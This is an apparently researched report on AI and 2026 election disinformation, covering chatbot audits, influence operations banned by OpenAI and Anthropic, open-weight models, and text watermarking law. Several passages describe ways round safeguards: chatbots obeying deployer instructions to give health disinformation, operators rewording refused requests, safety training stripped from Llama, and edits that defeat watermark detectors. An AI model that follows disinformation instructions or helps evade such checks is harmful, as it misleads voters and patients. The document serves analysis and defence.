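The contrast between text and pictures probably comes from what users ask for. Someone who asks whether voting machines are rigged wants to know whether a claim is true, so an accurate answer is also a safe one. A request for a picture of a woman at a ballot drop box makes no claim. A newspaper could want the picture as an illustration, and a film-maker or satirist might want the version with a thick stack of ballots. It becomes disinformation when somebody posts it as evidence, after the model's involvement has ended. Forged government documents have fewer innocent uses, so it is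 harder to excuse tools that produce them.

### The October retest

In October the Brennan Center repeated its image tests on six generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* that only one company had made real safety improvements.

| Product | First round | October |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasionally made realistic fakes | Consistently drew cartoons instead |
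| ChatGPT, fake Homeland Security memo | Slow version insisted on a "fictional" label; fast version removed it | Slow version refused; fast version drew a cartoon |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | No visible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |

ChatGPT's improvement is the best supported of these changes, because it was consistent across the election prompts and appeared in both modes. It also shows that a company can tighten such safeguards within months without blocking all election images. The evidence for a change in Meta AI is a single picture, which could be due to chance if the product refuses only some of the time. Gemini's change concerns labelling. A picture without a visible mark is more useful to a propagandist, even if the tool is no more willing to draw it.

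The companies were mostly free to decide these matters for themselves. At the meeting that Bode and Groome describe, the political scientist Lia Merivaki pointed out that no federal law governs the use of AI in elections. In 2024, technology companies signed an accord in Munich promising to protect elections from AI. Norden told Hendrix that he could no longer find the accord's website, or any recent reporting on whether the companies were keeping their promises.

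### When the customer wants disinformation

A model that rejects falsehoods by default may still spread them on a customer's instructions. In a 2025 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Modi and colleagues tested five leading models in health chatbots that were instructed to give disinformation. The chatbots did so in 88 of 100 answers to health questions. Four models gave disinformation in all 20 of their answers, and the fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in eight of 20.

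All five models are now obsolete, so the rates don't show how current products behave. The differences between the rates are more informative, because they suggest that developers had considerable control over the outcome. The models could presumably have debunked the same claims for an ordinary patient. Developers had trained them both to be accurate and to obey the business that deployed them, and four of them obeyed the business every time, at the expense of accuracy.

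### A false accusation in Texas

Refusals offer little protection when a chatbot answers an honest user's question from a dishonest source. Chatbots with web access search for pages relevant to a question and base their answers on some of the results. A propagandist can therefore reach a chatbot's users without an account, by publishing something that the search will find.

On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, more than 850,000 people saw it in its first day, before X suspended the account that had posted it. The network analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblowers,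 which had made a similar false accusation against the Democrat Tim Walz in the previous election cycle.

The video purported to show a former student of Talarico's. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported on 21 October that the real man had told fact-checkers it was not him. That morning, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overview (the summary above its search results) about the false claim, and all three repeated it. The AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter.

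A day is too short to train a large model on new material, so the claim almost certainly reached the chatbots through web search. Researchers use the term "data void" for a topic that people ask about before any reliable source has covered it. In the Council's analysis, a former head of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center points out that Storm-1516 may have meant the story only for social media, and the chatbots may simply have picked it up. The effect on a voter is much the same as seeing the story on X, except that a chatbot presents it as an answer, without the strange account name that might have aroused suspicion.

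Google and Microsoft had announced election safeguards in September, and Microsoft had acknowledged that election information changes quickly and can be incomplete. The Council on Foreign Relations recommends that chatbots warn users when their sources are few or thin. Such a warning would have helped in Texas. It would also appear on true scandals in their first hours, since those often begin with a single source too, but a day's delay seems a small harm compared with spreading a fabricated accusation during early voting.

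The video was part of a wider effort. Two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees told Politico that Russia was trying to discredit candidates for Congress, as Meduza reported in *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for Democrats* (2026). But Talarico's American opponents also used AI. In June, *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) described AI-generated ads from a conservative nonprofit group that skewed his words and positions. A chatbot company can treat a Russian forgery as a security problem, but if it refuses to help with domestic attack ads, it is making a decision about its own country's political debate.

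### The Pravda network

Some Russian operations publish so much that researchers suspect the material is meant partly for AI models. The Pravda network has nearly 300 websites that pose as legitimate news outlets, according to the news site Decode39. Eleven of them helped spread an invented Human Rights Watch report that 450 Ukrainians die every month trying to cross the river Tisza into Hungary to avoid the draft. According to Ukrainian officials, 70 people had died in four years while illegally crossing any of the country's borders. NewsGuard found in 2026 that Claude repeated the false claim.

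Articles from a network like this could enter a model's training data, as some state media does, or a chatbot could find them during a search. In March 2025 NewsGuard announced that the network had "infected" Western AI tools, after an audit in which all ten of the leading tools repeated its false claims. An audit of answers cannot by itself show how the claims got there, and the remedy depends on the route. Developers can exclude known propaganda sites from both training and search, but if the problem is a data void, meaning a lack of reliable information on a topic, someone also has to publish accurate reporting to fill it.

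Morgan Wack, who led the study of the DCWeekly propaganda site, has evidence for the second explanation. He told NPR for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and others also found that including fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers.

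### From 90% to under 10%

Published figures for how often chatbots fail on such subjects differ greatly. In June 2024, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on stories from 167 Russian-linked websites that posed as local news outlets. The chatbots repeated the stories 32% of the time, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Check your sources* (2024). Two years later, NPR and NewsGuard jointly tested six chatbots and got a better result. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI got a far worse result when it looked at election news in general.

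In December 2026, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) summarised a much larger audit that the two had just published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their software generated questions, some from Kremlin propaganda and some from ordinary news about Ukraine. It collected nearly 90,000 responses, about three from each model to each question.

| Audit | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
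|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, June 2024 | 570 prompts on 19 false stories | Repeating the false story | 32% |
| Forum AI, in The Star, May 2026 | More than 3,100 on news of all kinds | An error, bias or poor sources | 90% of election answers |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 30 on 15 false stories | Repeating the story, or a muddled answer | About 25% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 on Ukraine | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

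Forum AI reported a 90% failure rate mainly because it counted an answer as a failure if it was biased or cited a poor source, even when every statement in it was true. About 36% of the election answers contained a factual error.

The remaining differences have much to do with the questions. An audit's overall rate is an average, weighted by how many questions of each kind it includes. If w is the share of questions about fabricated stories, then

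$$\text{failure rate} = w \cdot f_{\text{fabricated}} + (1-w) \cdot f_{\text{ordinary}}$$

where each f is the model's failure rate on that kind of question. Imagine a chatbot that fails on 30% of questions about recent fabrications and 2% of ordinary ones. An audit that asks only about fabrications reports 30%. If only a tenth of the questions concern fabrications, the same chatbot scores 4.8%.

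The wording of prompts also affects what an audit measures. NPR and NewsGuard asked about each story once neutrally and once as though it were true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery, they asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it, and all six corrected the premise. Some prompts in the 2024 audit openly asked for disinformation, so its single score combines how well chatbots recognise falsehoods with how well they refuse to write them.

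Greene and Shapiro mainly blame the high earlier figures on small samples. With 30 questions, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and more in practice, because NPR's questions came in pairs about the same story. With 6,000 questions, the margin falls below one point. But a small sample is as likely to give too low a figure as too high a one, so sample size alone can't explain why the earlier results were consistently worse. It seems more likely that NewsGuard got higher rates because it chose specific, recently invented false claims, about which a chatbot may find little other material. Greene and Shapiro's questions covered broader themes of Kremlin propaganda, which have been reliably reported on for years. Their rate stayed below 10% even for the questions drawn from propaganda, and was lower still for the ordinary ones.

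Scoring also explains part of the gap, because NPR counted muddled answers as failures. Asked about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, for example, Meta AI attributed the false story to a French magazine that had never published it, and said only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Google objected that many of the answers counted as failures offered useful context, and that people rarely ask such questions. If such questions are rare, users seldom meet these errors, but a voter who asks about a rumour can still be misled.

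The ranking of the companies also changes with the measure, so a company could truthfully advertise whichever result suited it. In Greene and Shapiro's audit, Gemini never cited Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT was the one that rarely agreed with them. But NewsGuard had caught Claude repeating the story about the Tisza.

The large audit is the best evidence on whether chatbots routinely pass on Russian propaganda, and it shows that they do not. It is less helpful about events like those in Texas, because a chatbot can do well across thousands of questions and still repeat one fabricated accusation to everyone who asks about it on the day that matters.

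NPR also found that chatbots challenged the false stories more often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above those results challenged the stories less often than the links did. Microsoft Bing's summaries left most of the stories unchallenged, while Google's challenged most of them.

### What was known after the vote

In a Pew survey that Bode and Groome cite, only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the election. That is still roughly 20 million people, and it probably leaves out many who read an AI summary without asking for one. Google's AI Overview appeared for 27 of NPR's 30 questions.

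Most political questions to chatbots are factual. Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that users asked about things like the election date much more often than they asked whom to vote for. Greene tested answers about who can vote, and when, where and how, and found about 92% to 95% of them accurate. Some models declined to answer any election questions, a safeguard that also prevents people from using them to find their polling place.

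Every major commercial model did worse in Spanish. In September, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, had reported the same pattern in six models. The institute, which studies extremism and disinformation, gave each model 15 ordinary voter questions and five based on misleading claims. None of the models affirmed the misleading claims more than 4% of the time. But accuracy on the ordinary questions fell by 16% in Spanish, often because the answers left out exceptions or details that a voter would need. Four of the six models failed to give an accurate and complete answer to more than 40% of the Spanish questions. The safeguards against conspiracy theories were thus working well, but Spanish-speaking voters still got worse help with voting, which refusals could not have prevented.

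Just before the vote, McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that chatbots were recommending candidates as well as getting voting facts wrong. Campaigns had also begun using their own chatbots to talk to voters. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that these may give false information or make promises that the candidate does not endorse. The campaign writes these chatbots' instructions, so the developer's safeguards have to work even against the instructions of a paying customer.

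The tests recorded what the products would say or draw. The fake Talarico video was viewed 850,000 times before X acted, but that count doesn't show how many Texans believed it. None of this evidence shows whether AI changed the result of any race.

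## Banning influence operations from ChatGPT, and operators who run their own models

When a chatbot helps with something it should have refused, its developer can still act against the customer. On 8 October 2026, less than four weeks before the US midterms, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one in Russia and one in Iran, for their part in covert influence operations. OpenAI and Anthropic now regularly ban such accounts and publish reports about the bans. But a ban only works on people who depend on the company's servers, and some operators run open-weight models themselves.

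### From usage policy to public report

Enforcement starts with the usage policy, the developer's written rules on what customers may do. Anthropic's policy, for example, prohibits coordinated inauthentic behaviour, such as using many accounts to pose as unconnected people. OpenAI also bars access from Russia, and Anthropic from Iran, but operators in both countries have connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

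Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company's detection systems look for signs that a customer is planning a campaign, choosing targets or writing material. Anthropic can therefore notice an operation before any posts appear, whereas a social media platform usually has to wait for them.

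A single request may look ordinary. A customer in Kenya asked Claude for batches of 50 tweets that would read like spontaneous public comment. Many of them praised the energy minister, but the customer used the same routine to advertise retail brands. A regular pattern of requests can connect accounts that otherwise look separate. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 accounts to avoid detection, but used a program that always asked for 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 picture descriptions.

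Investigators then try to find out who is behind the accounts and what happened to the material. They can no longer see it once it leaves Claude, so they search public sources and use data from other companies. In one case, about 70 sites that posed as independent local newsrooms shared the same hosting and had published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Anthropic traced them to LKM Company, a French advertising agency whose sites took different political sides, apparently depending on who was paying.

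Anthropic bans the accounts and the organisation behind them, and adds the operation's habits to its detection systems in case the operators return. It also passes details such as web addresses and account names to other companies, and sometimes to the authorities. A tip from its rival OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan customer. When OpenAI shared what it knew about an Iranian operation, Meta confirmed that an Instagram account had an Iranian connection, according to OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024).

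Finally, the company may publish a report, which lets outsiders look for traces of the operation that it missed. The same company writes the rules, investigates, decides who broke them and imposes the penalty.

### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, OpenAI named the Russian operation "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, an invented person who supposedly led a think tank called the Social Research Center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The centre hired people in the region, who apparently did their research in good faith and wrote much of what it published. The operators mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation there, but they also tried to influence politics in Argentina and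 Bolivia.

The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models. According to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), the reports discussed wages, hiring and dismissals, which persuaded OpenAI that the Russians probably controlled the centre and were not just watching it or working for it.

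ChatGPT did produce some fakes, including supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In Ecuador, the operators spread a fake recording of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released another in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this.

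The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", used seven invented journalists to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to real publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, though one had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles, word their pitches and write reports on their own work. They also used it to write social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted little response. OpenAI thought the work resembled that of a firm for hire, but did not say who was responsible.

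A refusal could have prevented a forged document but would have done little against most of this work. Honest journalists also ask chatbots to polish articles and pitches, and ordinary employees ask them to write up the week's work. The deception was in the false name on the article and the hidden employer behind the think tank. A company can discover these only by looking at the account as a whole.

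### How OpenAI rates impact

Both companies use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI as an investigator. It has six categories and measures how far an operation's material spreads beyond where it started.

| Category | How far the material spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | The Kenyan tweets |
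| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms | LKM's 70 news sites |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The Bangladeshi fake news |
| 4 | Into established media | Bogus Bylines |
| 5 | Repetition by prominent people | Dark Clark |
| 6 | A policy response, violence or other concrete action | None in these reports |

Dark Clark was the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI had disrupted. Johnson attributes the rating to the fact-checks and official denials that the false claims provoked, since authorities tend to deny a story only once it has become too big to ignore. These responses are reasonable evidence that the claims reached many people but weaker evidence that people believed them, because a government facing protests may deny a frightening rumour before many people have heard it, and the denial then spreads the rumour further.

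The rating also covers the whole operation, including the employees' research, so it doesn't measure what ChatGPT contributed. OpenAI said both operations closely resembled complex campaigns from before AI, with some of the work made easier.

### Large networks with small audiences

OpenAI rated none of the five operations in its May 2024 report above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Nimmo said at the time that AI helped with volume and translation but not with the main problem of reaching people credibly (Michigan Public, 2024). Earlier sceptics had said much the same about distribution.

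Later cases mostly support his view. The operators of the Russian "Stop News" campaign came back after OpenAI exposed them in 2024. Their main African account on X had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets (OpenAI, 2025). Their 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them elsewhere or that the media had cited them.

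In June 2026 OpenAI described Chinese-origin campaigns against American data centres and tariffs. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* reports that the data centre campaign was rated Category 1.

The cases Anthropic described became more elaborate between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 the company described a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 political personas. Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas* reports that the service tracked each persona's actions and beliefs in a structured file, and that the personas often used humour or sarcasm to deflect accusations of being bots. The service aimed to build relationships slowly instead of going viral.

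A year later, a Turkish technology company had used Claude to build a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics. The platform managed about a thousand fake accounts on X, and used census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. Customers could set how many artificial views a politician received, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. Anthropic still rated the platform Category 2, because it found no evidence that the material had reached genuine communities.

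Researchers worried about persona networks like these after the persuasion experiments, but several hundred or a thousand accounts were not enough to win an audience. The evidence is incomplete because Anthropic stopped some operations early. A single persona can also deceive people without a large audience. One operation linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group used Claude to read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know that an AI was involved. The Breakout Scale gives little weight to such private deception.

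Influence operations usually reached the most people when an established outlet carried their material. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the work, and gave its only Category 4 rating to an operation that broadcast daily on a radio station in the Central African Republic. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI likewise found that stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than campaigns based on fake accounts.

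Propagandists have therefore worked hard to look respectable. Vanguard describes an earlier case in which an account holder, who sometimes wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, used an invented expert to comment on African politics. False credentials, books and an institution were enough to convince editors in newsrooms with few resources that the expert was real.

In August 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian-run "International Burke Institute" that posed as an Israel-based community of experts. Its website listed at least three current and former Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) experts, none of whom had heard of it, according to CFR's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. Much of its academic work appeared to be copied. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* puts the institute at the lower end of Category 3, since most posts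 got few views, though its Telegram channels reportedly had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Dark Clark's centre was harder to expose as a fake because it had real staff and original research.

### Operations that the companies missed

The rise from Category 2 in 2024 to Category 5 in 2026 doesn't prove that AI has made propaganda more effective, because OpenAI may have become better at finding large operations or may have come across an unusual one. Averaging the published ratings wouldn't show how dangerous misuse is either. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, and neither company has to report a case that embarrasses it.

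A company can also have a stake in what it reports. The Chinese-origin campaigns of June 2026 attacked the building of data centres, and a connected group of accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT user data had leaked. OpenAI wrote that the operators were testing narratives against a foundation of "US technological leadership". It acknowledged that they had achieved little, but a reader might still become more suspicious of ordinary people who object to a data centre near their homes, and OpenAI benefits from such data centres.

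Outsiders can't easily check some of the findings. OpenAI did not name the publications that ran the Iranian articles, so their readers can't tell which pieces to distrust. The operators' reports to their superiors are useful evidence of their intentions but poor evidence of success, because people have reason to exaggerate to their boss, so OpenAI looked for the results independently.

Detection can miss influence operations that use a model for ordinary tasks. For *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026), the investigators who write as All Eyes on Wagner obtained invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions from an influence network that works for Russian intelligence. OpenAI matched the ChatGPT subscriptions to a group of accounts and suspended them, though some were already inactive. The network had used the accounts mainly to translate and summarise press reviews about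 the Central African Republic, as thousands of legitimate customers might. A tip from the same investigators led Anthropic to the radio operation there.

Of Anthropic's nine cases, two began with outside tips and seven with its own detection or investigations. That doesn't mean it catches seven operations in nine, because the count leaves out those that nobody found. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake from two catches and the number of fish that appear in both. If a company finds n₁ operations on its service, outside investigators find n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

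$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the company finds nine operations, the investigators find six, and three are the same. The estimated total is 18, of which the two groups have found 12, so six remain undetected. The method assumes the searches are independent. If the groups share tips, or if some operators are so careless that everyone catches them, the overlap is larger and the estimate is too low. Companies don't publish the figures needed for even this rough calculation, although they could give them to an auditor.

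### After the ban

Banned operators often return. OpenAI disrupted two Iranian networks, Storm-2035 and the International Union of Virtual Media, in 2024, but later found them posting AI-written material again (*Iranian influence nexus*, 2025). Anthropic found the Kenyan tweets through a tip about someone who had reappeared on OpenAI's service, so the same activity had spread across two companies' products.

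Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that other operators moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards or enforcement caused them too much trouble, according to Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence. When operators run a model on their own computers, Anthropic cannot see what they do with it or cut off their access.

The Russian network CopyCop is the best-known propaganda operation of this kind. The security firm Recorded Future reported in 2025 that CopyCop had set up at least 200 new websites since March of that year, many posing as news outlets in the United States, France and Canada. CopyCop wrote articles with its own copies of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, altered to remove the safety training. Recorded Future treats CopyCop as the same network as Storm-1516, which researchers later linked to the false video about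 James Talarico in Texas.

Safety training changes a model's parameters, and anyone who has those parameters can train them again. A usage policy can forbid this, but the developer can't enforce it by closing an account or recalling copies that people have already downloaded. The guardrails in an open-weight model therefore work for people who want them or don't bother to change them.

### The case against relying on alignment

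Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar anticipated much of this in 2023 in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*. They considered methods that change the model itself, chiefly RLHF, and judged separately how well these protect against accidents, casual misuse and determined adversaries.

RLHF had done well against accidents, in their view. GPT-3 could already write a homework essay, but it was too likely to produce offensive stereotypes in response to an innocent prompt for a company to put it in front of the public. RLHF reduced this problem enough to make ChatGPT possible. (They had obvious slurs and abuse in mind; prejudice in a model's decisions is another matter.)

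Narayanan and colleagues thought alignment was useful against casual misuse, such as a teenager generating abusive messages, but only as one defence among several. Ordinary people use finished products and rarely have the time or skill to install and alter a model. The company that runs the product can scan for suspicious requests, limit the settings and block offenders. These defences don't have to be perfect, because one abusive message that gets through usually does limited damage. They compared this with content moderation on social media, where failures are common and mostly minor, and contrasted it with software security, where one failure can be disastrous.

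They thought alignment was pointless against anyone who could write code or had even a small budget. A government could train its own model. A scammer or propagandist could pay someone to remove the safety training from an existing one, and the open models of 2023 were already good enough for disinformation. Even a worldwide ban on new open models would not remove the old ones. They concluded that society must prepare for unaligned models and defend whatever adversaries attack, which for disinformation means social media.

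CopyCop fits this argument well, and so do the refusals Anthropic recorded, which stopped particular requests but not the operations. The radio operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The refusal may have protected those people, but the propaganda continued. In Malaysia, after Claude identified a dossier as political defamation, the operator softened the wording and carried on.

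Narayanan and colleagues were less successful in predicting which tools well-funded adversaries would use. They correctly wrote that such adversaries don't need ChatGPT, but people working for or alongside the Russian, Iranian and Chinese states have kept using it and Claude, often through VPNs. OpenAI called it "ironic" that the Chinese-origin campaign against American AI used an American model, and said it couldn't tell why. Convenience is a likely reason, because influence operations employ translators, editors and office managers as well as programmers, and they too use ready-made products.

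### What a ban can still achieve

A ban can at least delay an operator. Anthropic closed LKM's account before its network had built a genuine audience, although the network had already published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. A delay matters most just before an election, when a campaign that restarts a month later may be too late. Anthropic found material already prepared for Kenya's 2027 election, so that operator has plenty of time to start again.

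Moving to a self-run model also takes money and skill. Operators who only want plain text need little of either, since a model that fits on a laptop can write persuasive messages. More complex work is harder to replace. The Turkish company, for example, used Claude's coding tool to build the dashboards that controlled its fake accounts. But none of the influence operations that Anthropic described used its most powerful models, which suggests that an open-weight model somewhat weaker than the leading ones would be good enough for many operators. Moving will probably take less money and skill as open-weight models improve.

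The best reason to keep catching operators on hosted services is that they reveal information about themselves. The Iranian propagandists in Anthropic's report hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly mentioned their institutions and roles to Claude. Dark Clark's operators described their own management. If they had run Llama on their own computers, OpenAI would have had no such record. This advantage may shrink as operators read the reports and become more careful. It also depends on companies being able to examine customers' conversations, and they could use the same access to find dissidents or whistleblowers.

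This reply is compatible with most of what Narayanan and colleagues argued. They were judging alignment, not account monitoring, and they considered searching a product's logs for offending users a useful fallback. The reply does weaken the impression that developers can do nothing about a funded adversary, since they can act for as long as the adversary finds their products convenient.

Their advice to defend social media is also too narrow. A platform can look for a thousand fake accounts that behave alike, whichever model writes the posts. It has much less evidence of deception when a real news outlet shares an article by an invented journalist, or when a think tank's employees believe their employer is genuine. Bogus Bylines had to deceive editors, so editors are well placed to stop the next such operation. They could require a video call and proof of identity from new contributors, but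 they would then lose some writers in countries such as Iran who have to hide their names from the police.

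## Labels and watermarks under EU and California law

Someone who sees a picture on social media usually has nobody to ask where it came from. Since August 2026, laws in the European Union and California have required AI companies to embed information about the origin of AI-generated content in the content itself.

### Three ways to mark content

A visible label is a caption, an icon or a logo in the corner of a picture. People can read it without software, but they can also easily crop it out. DLA Piper (2026) distinguishes this kind of disclosure from marking, which embeds a signal for machines to detect. The two main forms of marking are signed metadata and statistical watermarks.

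Signed metadata is a record attached to a file. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. An image generator records which tool made the picture and when. It adds a hash, a short code computed from the content that changes if anyone alters a pixel, and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Checking software recomputes the hash and verifies the signature, so the check fails if a forger changes the record or moves it to another picture. But anyone can delete the record, and a screenshot doesn't copy it.

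A statistical watermark consists of slight changes to the content's pixels, sound or choice of words, so it can survive copying that loses the metadata. Detecting it requires a statistical test, which can miss a watermark or report one that isn't there.

### Counting green words

In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the best-known watermark for text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and scores every possible next token. As *WaterJudge* (2024) explains, the scheme uses the previous token to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a bonus, δ, to every green token's score, which multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ. The lists change at every step, so no word is favoured throughout the text.

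The detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. It needs neither the model nor the prompt. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green at each step, someone who has never seen the lists will use about γT green tokens in a text of T tokens. The detector compares this with the actual number, g:

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

It reports a watermark if z exceeds a chosen threshold, as *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) describes.

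Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and the detector counts 130 green tokens. Chance alone would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1, so the z-score is 30/7.1, or about 4.2. About one in 90,000 human-written texts would score that high by chance. A platform that used this threshold on a million human-written texts would wrongly flag about 11.

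The test is much weaker on short texts. If 65% of the tokens are green in a text of 50 tokens, z falls to 2.1, which about one in 60 human-written texts would reach. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the formula also slightly underestimates the rate of false alarms when the green list always has exactly the same size. The paper instead assigns each token to a list independently, which allows an exact test.

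The watermark is weakest where one token is much more likely than the rest. If green and red tokens are equally likely, a bonus of δ = 2 raises the chance of a green token from 50% to 88%. If a single red token has a 99% probability, as the next word of a famous quotation might, the same bonus raises the chance of a green token only from 1% to about 7%. A larger bonus makes the watermark easier to detect, but *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) notes that it also degrades the text.

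Editing weakens the watermark too. If someone rewrites half of the 200 tokens, the expected number of green ones falls from 130 to about 115, and z falls to 2.1. The actual drop is larger because each new token also changes the green list for the token after it.

A provider must also decide who can run the detector. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) treats the green list as a secret key. Publishing the key would let anyone check a text, but it would also let people evade detection by avoiding green words, or make human text look machine-written by using many of them.

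Google's SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Nature* in 2024, picks each token through a knockout tournament instead of using a green bonus. The candidates are drawn according to the model's ordinary probabilities. In each match, the candidate that scores higher on a secret function wins, and ties are broken at random. Each round uses a different function. The detector checks whether a text's tokens score higher on these functions than chance would predict.

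Unlike the green-list method, the version that Google tested on Gemini leaves each token's probability unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. Google compared user ratings across nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no loss of quality. SynthID-Text has the same difficulty with short, predictable or heavily edited text. Google also uses the SynthID name for its image, audio and video watermarks, which work differently.

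### Article 50 and its code of practice

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, the companies that build generative systems, and deployers, the people and organisations that use them professionally. Providers must put machine-readable marks on generated text, images, audio and video. Deployers must tell people when content is a deepfake, meaning it resembles real people, places or events and falsely appears authentic. According to the European Commission, deployers must also disclose that AI wrote a text if it informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

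Content counts as a deepfake only if it is realistic. DLA Piper notes that pictures that defy the laws of nature need no disclosure, so a picture of a politician riding a dragon is exempt, but a realistic picture of a police raid that never happened must be disclosed.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the act in July 2026. Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that systems placed on the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to mark their output from that date, while older systems had until 2 December. Deployers got no extension. The marking rules now apply to all systems.

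The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out technical measures for meeting these duties. Signatories can use it to show that they comply, while other companies have to show the authorities that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Under its terms, the EU's AI Office will review the code at least every two years.

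Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes the main measures. Providers generally need two layers of marking, such as signed metadata and a watermark, because neither is good enough alone. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs only one layer, and text under 200 tokens needs no watermark. The arithmetic above may explain why the code's drafters chose a limit of about that size.

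Signatories must also offer a detector, normally for free. By 2 February 2027 their watermark detectors must work together, so that a fact-checker doesn't need to try every company's tool. According to IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, signatories' systems must, where technically feasible, keep any metadata already in files that users upload, and their terms must forbid users from removing it.

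The act allows fines for breaches of Article 50 of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments expanded the office's role.

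### California's version

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, but the legislature rewrote much of it through SB 1000, which became law on 30 September. The act had covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. It now covers any generative system publicly accessible in California, with a few exemptions, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

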